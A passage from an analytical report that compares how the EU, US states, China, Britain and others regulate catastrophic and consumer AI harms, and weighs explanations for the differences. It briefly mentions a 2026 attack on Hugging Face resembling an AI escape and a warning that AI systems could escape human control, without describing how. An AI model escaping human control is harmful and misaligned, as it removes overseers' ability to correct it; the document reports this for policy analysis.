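| Which models and developers? | Medium: most public chatbots, but not internal use | Not known: no full list of tested models | Low: perhaps none so far | Low: none bound |
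| Which harms count? | Low in binding tests, high in guidance | High: weapons, hacking, loss of control | Medium: risks in general | Medium: severe risks, in voluntary codes |
| What must developers do? | Medium: test and filter content | Low: nothing specific | Medium: assess, reduce and report | Low: try to cooperate |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | High for content, low for catastrophe | Low: government | Low: government | Low: government |
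| Who verifies? | Not known for catastrophic risks | High: government experts, if given access | Low: mostly the developer | Low: mostly the developer |
| What powers, and has it used them? | High powers; use against catastrophic risk not known | Low: none to compel | Medium: correction orders, no fines yet | Low: advice |
| Who is exempt? | Low: internal use and research | Low: everyone, by law | Low: most models, and defence | Low: everyone, by law |

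China is the hardest to score. Its regulator does not explain why it rejects or delays a model, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever held one back over weapons or hacking. Officials may also give companies instructions that do not appear in any published standard. China's nearest equivalent to Britain's institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a platform for well-connected experts, and there is little public evidence that it tests models before release.

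Britain publishes much more, but the institute does not disclose everything it finds, and its agreements with developers are mostly private. Outsiders cannot tell how often a company has refused access or released a model against the institute's advice. Those cases would show how far voluntary testing can substitute for a law.

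## Who is stricter about consumer harms from AI?

The EU has the widest set of rules on consumer harm from AI, but it has postponed the most demanding ones until December 2027 or later. American states are stricter about chatbots for children, and China was the first of these jurisdictions to require labels on most AI-generated content. Jurisdictions are easier to compare on consumer harms than on catastrophic ones because consumer harms have already happened often enough for legislatures and courts to respond publicly.

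### Discrimination in hiring and lending

The AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to *AI Act*, an official summary by the European Commission. The next tier, "high-risk" uses, includes software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers, or marks exams.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before sale. Developers of hiring and credit software carry out that assessment themselves. Among the stand-alone uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need an assessment by an outside body.

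None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. There is some support for this. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for enforcement. Critics saw a retreat under industry pressure. Before the law passed, the Heinrich Böll Stiftung reported that more than 120 civil society groups had called the wider package of digital reforms "the biggest rollback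 of digital rights in EU history". The amendment did not change the date for frontier model duties, and National Law Review warns companies against treating it as a general pause.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules exempt systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that begins selling a biased hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version to new customers for years. Software rarely stays the same for long, so the exemption should cover fewer systems over time, but companies now have 16 more months to qualify for it.

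Europeans have some protection in the meantime. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

#### Colorado's retreat

In 2024 Colorado passed the American law closest to the EU's high-risk rules. It imposed a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and required annual impact assessments, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which drops both the duty of care and the assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

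The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is mostly about what people can find out after a decision. Suppose a company's software ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20. The company must tell applicants that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

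Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's legal challenge delays it. The challenge was still pending in May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Texas requires less of companies. Its law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Bowen and Lölfing point out in *Patchwork vs Framework* that a discriminatory effect alone does not prove a violation. Software that rejects far more black applicants than white ones would therefore be legal under this statute if nobody intended it to discriminate. Companies also get 60 days to fix a violation before they face a penalty.

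Other American rules are stricter and already in force. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, more than four years before the EU's duties will apply. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop prioritizing cases based only on discriminatory effects. Private plaintiffs can still bring such cases, and in May 2025 a judge allowed an age-discrimination claim against the hiring-software company Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action.

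South Korea overtook the EU because of the EU's delay. Its AI Basic Act treats hiring and loan decisions as "high-impact" and requires risk management, explanations and human supervision. These duties have applied since January 2026, though without fines during the grace period. China's 2021 privacy law requires automated decisions to be fair and lets people refuse decisions that a computer makes alone, much as EU data protection law does.

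### Undisclosed chatbots and unlabelled deepfakes

The EU kept its transparency rules nearly on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, a realistic but false image, recording or video, has to disclose it. Developers must also put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks to systems already on sale.

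The rules also cover some things people might never notice. Gao's example is a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions to choose which advertisements to show them. The shop now has to put up a sign. Companies that break the rules face the same maximum fines as frontier developers. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a code of practice on marking and labelling.

China finished its labelling rules for AI-generated content in March 2025, and they took effect that September, 11 months before the EU's. They create what the University of Turku describes as a dual-labelling regime, with one label that people can see or hear and another hidden in the file's data. Online platforms also have to look for the hidden label and warn users about content that seems to be synthetic. These checks could catch a fake whose maker left off the visible label, which a duty on the maker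 alone would not. It is harder to establish how often Chinese regulators punish violations.

Some American states acted earlier but more narrowly. California has prohibited undisclosed bots since 2019, but only where someone uses one deceptively to sell something or influence a vote. Utah's 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and bans advertising in the chat and sharing users' personal data. California's AB 853, which Stanford HAI lists among the laws of October 2025, requires developers of generative AI to include data about where content came from. Bowen and Lölfing overlook this law when they write that no American state has an equivalent of the EU's machine-readable marks.

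### Sexual deepfakes

The amending law that delayed the EU's high-risk duties also added a ninth banned practice. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirmed the start date.

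The ban applies to developers of systems made to produce such material, such as "nudification" apps. It also applies to developers of systems built for other purposes if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of them without much technical work and the systems lack adequate safeguards. A general image generator that undresses anyone in a photograph on request would therefore be illegal, but one with good filters would be legal even if an expert could defeat them by altering the model. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

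This is the strictest approach to the tools themselves, because it lets regulators act before anyone has made an image with a particular product. But the EU was responding to a harm that was already known, since the preamble to its law cites the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason for acting.

American federal law focuses on distribution. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and, since May 2026, has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It is the only federal statute that specifically addresses any of the AI harms in this section, and it does not require makers of image generators to add filters. California has gone further by extending its law on non-consensual deepfakes, and Texas bans systems for generating child sexual abuse material.

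Britain announced in February 2025 that it would make it a crime to possess or supply AI tools for generating child abuse images. South Korea has been the harshest on individuals. Since 2024 its courts have been able to imprison people for up to three years for knowingly possessing or watching sexual deepfakes.

### Companion chatbots and children

American states are clearly ahead of the EU on the risks of companion chatbots. California's first law on them, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires disclosure and a procedure for users who mention suicide. In September Governor Newsom signed a much stricter law, which *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains in detail. The new law defines companion chatbots by what they can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as friends or partners.

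A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it admits children, then from July 2027 it also has to:

- assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot;
- publish a child safety policy;
- turn off the chatbot's long-term memory of conversations by default;
- alert a linked parent, or connect the child directly to a crisis line, when there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm;
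- submit to independent audits.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that other bills in the same package limit chatbot sessions.

From 1 January 2027, New York will ban 12 categories of companion chatbot features for users under 18, including claims to be a real person or have feelings, flattery, sexual material and encouragement to keep secrets. The attorney general can sue, and a court could shut the chatbot down and order the company to destroy data, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Companies must offer at least one way to prove age without a government identity document and delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

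New York's list may be difficult to enforce because it is so broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, told the Associated Press that several categories are vague or undefined, so it is unclear how to distinguish ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. For example, a chatbot that praises a child's homework might count as flattering the child.

These laws may also last longer than other state AI laws, since Trump's December 2025 order against state regulation spares child safety.

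China has also acted on companion chatbots. Its 2026 rules on AI that imitates human relationships prohibit virtual partners for minors. The December 2025 draft also proposed reminders after two hours of continuous use and having a human take over when a user threatens suicide. The Chinese and American rules cover very similar subjects.

The EU has no law specifically about companion chatbots. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, but a regulator would have to prove both the exploitation and the harm. National data protection authorities have sometimes acted instead. Italy's authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, partly because of the risk to children, and later fined its developer €5 million. The order came nearly three years before California's first companion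 chatbot law took effect, but it applied to only one company.

The American laws are strict, but they came after the harm. Stanford HAI reports that scrutiny of companion chatbots increased in August 2025, after a widely reported teenage suicide. Precaution depends on timing as well as strictness, so these laws are less precautionary than their contents suggest.

### Unsafe products

Medical devices, cars and machines had safety rules before they contained AI. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI-based medical devices before sale, and the EU requires outside certification for most devices with more than a low risk. So while delaying the AI Act's product rules to 2028 leaves European patients without some extra checks for AI, such as tests of the training data, the ordinary safety checks still apply.

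The amending law also reduces the number of products the AI Act will cover. It moves machinery to separate rules, which must offer a similar level of protection by August 2028. It also excludes AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless a failure would endanger someone. Software that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close would still count, while software that only schedules the arm's maintenance probably would not.

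American regulators can force changes to cars after sale. In December 2023, after a federal investigation into crashes, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to add driver warnings to its Autopilot system. In Europe, a new type of car needs official approval before sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards. Europe is therefore somewhat stricter before sale, mainly because of older laws on cars.

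### Rules in advance and lawsuits afterwards

Bowen and Lölfing argue that the EU's risk tiers control access to the market, while American ones trigger enforcement after something has gone wrong. This describes Colorado and Texas well, but it has been less true of California since September, because Adam's Law requires a risk assessment before release.

Lawsuits matter more in the United States, where they seem to have led companies to change their products. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company. In October 2025 Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company that several families had sued, said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. No court ordered either change, and both companies also faced pressure from legislators and a federal inquiry, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the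 reason. A year later eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

Federal agencies can have a similar effect when they choose to act. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years because its system had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters. But in December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cited Trump's AI Action Plan when it cancelled one of its earlier orders against a company whose AI tool could write fake reviews. Companies therefore cannot rely on such an agency to be consistently strict or lenient.

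The EU has strengthened its liability law. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. Harm includes medically recognised psychological damage.

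The third step is often the hardest with AI, because nobody outside the company can see how the system works. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager in Lyon to harm himself. His family could ask a court to make the developer disclose evidence. If the case were still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court could presume that the product was defective or had caused the injury, as long as the family showed that this was likely. In an American court, the family might first have to argue that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida accepted that Character.AI's app could be a product for claims about its design. But American juries can award punitive damages, which probably worry companies more than the typical European award.

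The directive does not cover discrimination. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier for people with fault-based claims, including job applicants rejected by biased software, to obtain evidence and to establish that the developer's fault led to the result. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. With the high-risk rules postponed as well, a rejected applicant in Europe has to depend mainly on equality and data protection law until at least December 2027.

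### Who is stricter on each risk

The table compares enacted law as of December 2026, including laws that take effect later. The confidence rating reflects how likely the result is to hold after a closer look at enforcement.

| Harm | EU or American states? | Other jurisdictions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring and credit | EU, but its main rules start in December 2027 | South Korea has similar duties in force | Medium |
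| Undisclosed chatbots | EU | South Korea also requires disclosure | High |
| Unlabelled deepfakes | EU | China acted earlier and also binds platforms | Medium |
| Sexual deepfakes | EU on tools | South Korea is harsher on people who possess or watch them | Medium |
| Companion chatbots and children | American states, led by California and New York | China is probably close to them | High |
| Unsafe products | EU, slightly | Mostly older law everywhere | Low |

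This ranking only partly matches the one for catastrophic harm. The EU is near the top of both. China ranks much higher here, because its binding rules cover labels and companion chatbots but do not require tests for help with bioweapons. Britain ranks lower, because its strength is a testing institute for severe risks and it has passed few AI-specific consumer rules. The US federal government also ranks lower. It took a frontier model offline over hacking, but on consumer harm it has one narrow statute and has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. South Korea's consumer rules already apply to ordinary companies, while its frontier duties may not apply to anyone. Japan relies mainly on general law and guidance for both kinds of harm.

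American states differ most in what they require for each kind of harm. California requires independent audits of chatbots that children use, but legislators removed the audit requirement from its frontier AI law. In New York, a court can shut down a companion chatbot that flatters a 15-year-old, but the state's frontier AI law does not let anyone order a dangerous model to be taken off the market.

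The EU made its frontier AI rules enforceable before its high-risk rules. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a frontier developer that neglects the risk of its model helping someone build a bioweapon, but nobody can yet fine a company under the high-risk rules for selling biased hiring software.

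## What explains the differences between jurisdictions?

Scholars tried to explain why Europe and the United States worry about different risks long before either had a rule on frontier AI. In 2002 Wiener and Rogers examined five explanations. Vogel later gave three for the reversal he saw after 1990: changes in public opinion, in leaders' preferences and in the criteria for making policy. Public opinion is close to what Wiener and Rogers call risk perception, so the two lists together contain seven explanations.

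| Explanation | Example from earlier risks | What it predicts for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to the risk | Bans on British beef cost Americans less than Europeans | Stricter rules where caution is cheap |
| Political systems | Proportional voting gave Green parties seats in Europe | Stricter rules where small parties have seats |
| Risk perceptions | Europeans saw modified food as unnatural | Stricter rules where people worry more |
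| Trade protection | Europe's hormone ban shielded small farmers | Stricter rules where the developers are foreign |
| Legal systems | Injury lawsuits made advance rules less urgent in America | Fewer advance rules where suing is easy |
| Leaders' preferences | American politicians split along party lines | Strictness changes with the party in power |
| Criteria for policy | American officials asked for more scientific certainty | Earlier rules where officials accept weaker evidence |

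Wiener and Rogers found counterexamples to all five explanations they considered. For example, scandals over mad cow disease and infected blood may have taught Europeans to distrust official assurances about food. But Americans have a stronger tradition of distrusting government, and they accepted the food that Europeans distrusted. Wiener and Rogers thought several explanations together might explain the differences better than any one alone.

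The explanation most flattering to governments is that they weighed the costs and benefits and tailored their rules to the risk. An engineered pandemic would reach every country, so all of them would gain from preventing one, but strict rules would mostly burden the countries with leading labs. Countries without such labs should therefore be the strictest. The EU fits this prediction fairly well, but Japan has no leading lab and requires almost nothing. Its ministers may think that American companies would ignore a Japanese rule, but they have not published an analysis of whether they would. Wiener and Rogers made the same complaint about rules on beef and blood, where neither the United States nor Europe had published the case-by-case analysis that would show tailoring. The European Commission assessed the AI Act's likely effects in 2021, before lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose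 AI models.

### Does public worry predict strict rules?

A popular explanation is that some national cultures are more cautious than others. Weber and Ancker (2010), in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, break this idea into measurable parts. Whether people take a risk depends on the return they expect, how large they think the risk is, and how much risk they will accept for a given return. Two countries could therefore have different rules because people in one perceive a greater risk, or because they tolerate less of the same risk.

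The evidence favours differences in how people perceive risk. In a 1998 experiment, people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland said what they would pay for risky investments. The Chinese participants saw the least risk and offered the most, while the Americans saw the most risk and offered the least. The national differences in price disappeared once the researchers accounted for how risky each person thought the investments were.

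The researchers suggested that Chinese families cushion financial losses, making the same gamble less dangerous in China. In a later experiment, Chinese participants took more risks than Americans with money, but not in choices about medicine or academic work, where relatives cannot absorb a loss. This is evidence against a general national attitude to risk. But these experiments did not study AI policy, and Weber and Ancker say that researchers still have to show how such differences affect precaution in Europe and the United States.

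If perception drives policy, the countries that see most danger in AI should regulate it most strictly. The 2026 surveys suggest otherwise. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reports on a poll of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries:

| Public | Say AI's effect on society is already negative | Binding rules on catastrophic AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | Three states; no federal statute |
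| Britain | 46% | None |
| Continental Europe | 35% | AI Act |

Britain has the clearest mismatch between public opinion and regulation. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products make 62 percent of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50 percent across 32 countries. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey that asked people in 11 countries whether they wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI. More than four in five Britons did, but Britain still has no such authority. Support was lowest, at around 60 percent, in Italy and South Korea, which both have binding AI laws.

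The causation could also run the other way, with strict rules making people calmer. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found in *How People Around the World View AI* that more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. According to Stanford HAI, only 31 percent of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI, the lowest share in a comparison of countries that averaged 54 percent. But trust probably explains only part of the gap. Weber and Ancker cite a study of four European countries in which trust only weakly predicted how large people thought risks were.

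Dessewffy offers simpler explanations, noting that Europe has seen fewer job losses that people blame on AI and fewer fights over data centres, and that more than 40 percent of people in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Hungary have no firm view of AI's merits. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also found more optimism than concern across 37 countries, but high levels of worry in the West.

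#### Worried Americans and a permissive Congress

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys of Americans that used different wording. In every one, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited respondents was about two to one. Federal duties on frontier developers were introduced and removed between the two polls, so opinion and policy moved in opposite directions after 2024.

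Americans also want rules on the most extreme risks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People often agree with anything described as "safety", but this question did mention slower development. The results are also surprising given Wiener's argument that the public neglects rare catastrophes. Films and news about rogue AI may explain this by making the catastrophe unusually easy to imagine.

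But people can express concern about AI in a survey without voting on it, and politicians respond more to issues that decide votes. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI but rank it below issues such as inflation. Navigator is a progressive project, but independent pollsters have found similar demand. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23 percent of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither, so neither party has much to gain by making AI its issue.

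The public worries mainly about harms that frontier laws don't address. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found pessimism about jobs and inequality in a 37-country survey. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI agents, and 33 percent said the reverse. Legislators can respond to much of this with laws on deepfakes and children's chatbots, as American legislators have. Public opinion therefore seems to predict consumer rules better than frontier rules.

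### Whose companies pay?

Protectionism is one possible explanation, since the AI Act's heaviest duties fall mainly on American companies. Commercial interests have influenced precautionary rules before. Some European officials said openly that bans on hormones in beef and milk served to protect small farmers, and the United States supported phasing out CFCs partly because its chemical companies were ahead on substitutes. But Wiener and Rogers were reluctant to treat trade as a general explanation for precaution, because many precautionary rules, such as those on guns and blood donors, have little to do with it.

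The negotiations over the AI Act do not fit well with the theory that the EU regulates AI to disadvantage American companies. CSIS reports that the governments of member states were the most reluctant to put duties on frontier developers. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising developer in Mistral, which a former French digital minister was advising, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. After the deal, President Macron complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. If France and Germany had wanted to use the rules against American companies, they would probably not have opposed them.

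They asked for looser rules to protect their own companies. The compromise, roughly halfway between the two positions, set general duties and left the details to a voluntary code. It also spared Mistral the heaviest duties at first, because the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP probably covered only one or two American models at the time.

California was the first to act, even though most of the leading American labs have their headquarters there and the state gets a lot of tax revenue from technology companies. This is hard to explain with any theory about industry, since California should then have been among the last. One likely reason is that companies cannot easily avoid its rules by moving, because they would still want to do business in a state of nearly 40 million people. Legislators in Sacramento also hear directly from the researchers who worry most about these models, many of whom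 live in the state.

The veto of SB 1047 and the removal of audit clauses in California and New York suggest that industry had more influence over what the laws require. According to CSIS, an early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, but legislators removed that clause. Illinois, which has no leading lab, kept its audit requirement.

Some companies support regulation. While the states were debating their bills, Anthropic published a proposed transparency law for legislators to copy, which would require disclosures only from the largest developers. The laws that passed are much closer to that proposal than to SB 1047. Anthropic may have persuaded legislators, or it may have anticipated what they were already likely to accept.

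### Leaders, parties and the evidence they ask for

Vogel argues that European policymakers came to support stricter rules while American ones divided along party lines. His point about American policymakers fits AI policy well. All three states with frontier laws have Democratic governors and legislatures. At the federal level, the reporting duties Biden imposed ended as soon as Trump took office.

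Voters are less divided by party than their leaders are. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But Navigator Research found that 61 percent of Republicans want more regulation, and 54 percent told Labow's pollsters that AI is developing too fast. Republican politicians don't uniformly oppose state rules either. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

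Observers usually infer leaders' preferences from their policies, which makes it impossible to disprove that preferences explain the policies. A fairer test is to predict policies from what leaders said beforehand. Trump's 2025 plan attacked "red tape", but his Commerce Department later barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, which Biden's never did. His stated preferences predicted his policies well until Mythos appeared, but poorly for the next two months.

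The theory about Green parties, which Vogel also adopted after critics attacked his original three factors, explains the differences less well. American states use winner-take-all elections that keep small parties out of their legislatures, but three of them have frontier AI laws.

The idea that American criteria require more proof fits only some of the evidence. The AI Act covers reasonably foreseeable harm, while Newsom cited thin evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. But a year later he signed a law that also rests on foreseeable risk, although no catastrophe had happened in between. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models on one report of a possible weakness. Wiener and colleagues had already found a problem with this explanation for earlier risks. Presidents Carter and Reagan began requiring cost-benefit analysis of major rules at least a decade before Vogel's supposed turning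 point, and the EU adopted similar requirements from 2001. If such analysis restrains precaution, the timing does not fit in either the US or the EU.

### Federalism, lawmaking and lawsuits

The United States has 50 state legislatures, and any of them can act while Congress is stuck. In 2025 they considered nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted about 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Suppose each state had only a 5 percent chance of passing a frontier law in a given period, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

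1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92.

If each of the 50 American states independently had a 5 percent chance of passing a strict AI law, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92 percent. A country with a single legislature and the same appetite for regulation would have a 5 percent chance. State legislators copy each other, so their decisions are not independent and the true figure for the states would be lower. Still, federalism can produce a strict law somewhere without Americans being any more cautious than other people. Comparisons between the EU and "the American states" are also often comparisons with the strictest of the 50. The EU's members have less room to go further on their own, because the AI Act is meant to harmonise their rules.

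EU laws are slow to pass and hard to repeal, because both require the agreement of the Parliament and a large majority of national governments. The AI Act's frontier chapter survived the 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, even though many leaders had become more worried about competitiveness. In the United States, the need for broad agreement has kept Congress from passing a comparable law, so presidents govern by executive order and their successors undo the orders.

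Institutions may determine who can make a rule and how long it lasts, but they don't determine whether a government wants to regulate. In Britain, a government with a large majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it likes. Labour had such a majority and had promised to legislate on frontier AI, but it still has not done so.

Lawsuits are the other half of the institutional explanation. If the threat of being sued makes advance rules less necessary, places with strong liability should have fewer of them. AI regulation within the United States does not follow this pattern, since California regulates frontier developers in advance and has also sued OpenAI. The EU extended strict product liability to software while it was bringing the AI Act into force. Both California and the EU seem to treat liability and advance rules as complements.

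### Did the incidents of 2026 change policy?

A vivid accident doesn't always lead to stricter rules, even if people worry most about dangers they can easily recall. France had lived through a scandal over HIV in its blood supply, but in 2000 it chose to keep accepting blood donors who had travelled to Britain during the mad cow epidemic, while the United States turned them away.

All the frontier statutes discussed here predate the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain them. The Illinois governor signed the most recent one ten days before the company disclosed the break-in. The laws were precautionary in the sense that legislators did not wait for an accident.

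The attack had more effect on how governments use the powers they have. California sued OpenAI, the European Commission began preparing investigations, and China's safety guidance now describes an escape much like this one. The White House accord also came after the attack, and three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI systems could escape human control. Sacchi and Buzzelli think the resignation may be a turning point in the politics of AI. The timing suggests that the attack and the resignation influenced the accord, but the administration had been negotiating with the same companies since the spring.

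The Mythos episode influenced Washington more than any other, although it was a demonstration of ability with no victims. Officials could see at once what such a model might do to their own networks. Nobody has given them a comparable demonstration with a pathogen, which may be part of why federal policy focuses much more on hacking than on biological threats.

The attack did not much change how Americans expect AI to affect their own lives. In March, 55 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 53 percent in September.

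### Does rivalry with China weaken precaution?

The Trump administration itself explains its policy as a response to competition. CSIS describes a deliberate shift towards winning the AI race, particularly against China. A government that fears falling behind has a reason not to slow its own companies if it expects its rivals to carry on, and a reason to stop foreigners from using or stealing the best models. Rivalry can therefore explain why the administration is hands-off at home yet abruptly banned foreign access to Fable.

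Competition with China does not explain the changes over time. Biden was also competing with China, yet he required safety reports while restricting chip exports. The repeal in January 2025 was not a response to a Chinese breakthrough, because DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Politicians in Washington then took R1 as a reason to go faster, while legislators in New York briefly tried to bring cheap models like it under their safety bill.

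Elsewhere, the effect of rivalry is easier to see in language than in law. CSIS points out that the international AI summits began with a focus on safety at Bletchley in 2023, then became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in 2025 and the "AI Impact Summit" in India in 2026. The discussion moved towards investment and national sovereignty. China's leaders are also concerned about competition because they want to catch up, and their registration rules do not cover research or internal use. The government may have wanted to avoid holding back its labs, but a regulator that mainly cares about public speech would probably make the same choice.

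### The Brussels effect and the same few experts

The explanations so far treat each government's decisions as independent, but rules may also spread between jurisdictions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through the EU's market. A company that wants to sell in Europe must meet European standards, and often finds it cheaper to apply them everywhere than to run two versions of its product. It may then lobby for similar rules at home so that its competitors there bear the same costs. Vogel had earlier described a "California effect", named after that state's limits on car exhaust.

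Bradford's theory has five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, a regulatory target that can't easily leave, such as consumers, and a product that is hard to divide by region. Frontier AI meets some of these. Europe's market is large, its consumers will stay, and a company that tests a model for bioweapon risks doesn't need to repeat the test for each country. But the AI Office is short of staff, and its strictest rules are voluntary. Companies can also easily release a model in some regions and not others. Meta, for instance, withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed regulatory uncertainty.

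The dates are also a problem for the theory. According to CSIS, the first internationally influential document on frontier AI governance was American. Biden's 2023 order set a compute threshold that most state bills still use, and it became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were drafting their own chapter around then. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, a month before the Commission published the final Code of Practice. The states' definition of catastrophic risk does not come from EU law either.

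CSIS proposes instead that the rules evolved together because the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and, soon after it was vetoed, took charge of a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, was vice-chair of another group on the Code and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned. Many of the same campaign groups, some funded by the same philanthropists, took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did the few companies that build frontier models. State legislators also coordinated, and once California had passed its law, other states moved towards it as a template.

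The CSIS account is persuasive about why the rules resemble each other. Nearly every text CSIS compared includes the publication of safety frameworks, risk assessment and mitigation. But the account should be read with its purpose in mind, because CSIS is urging a US administration that dislikes European regulation to accept the state laws and not to see them as imported. Laura Caroli, one of the two authors, now advises a political group in the European Parliament. Neither fact makes the account wrong, and the dates support it.

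Advice from the same experts cannot explain the differences. If Bengio gave similar advice in Sacramento and Brussels, that advice is not why the EU's Code calls for outside evaluators while California's law does not. Local politics must explain that difference, and company opposition is the most obvious candidate. Shared expert advice also explains little about China's binding rules, which officials designed around political content.

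Some EU influence is visible in consumer law, notably in the Colorado statute that the state later abandoned. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits Trump's December 2025 order for such retreats, although Colorado had already postponed its law in summer 2025. The Center also expects companies to follow the strictest common standard of California, New York and Illinois nationwide, much as many companies applied EU data protection law worldwide. This would be another example of the California effect.

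South Korea borrowed from both the US and the EU. It uses the American compute threshold for frontier models, and its duties for "high-impact" uses resemble the EU's. *Convergence, Divergence, and Complexity in US and European Risk Regulation* (Wiener 2003) calls this hybridization. Legal systems exchange parts, and a country can end up with a mixture that matches neither source.

### What seven cases can prove

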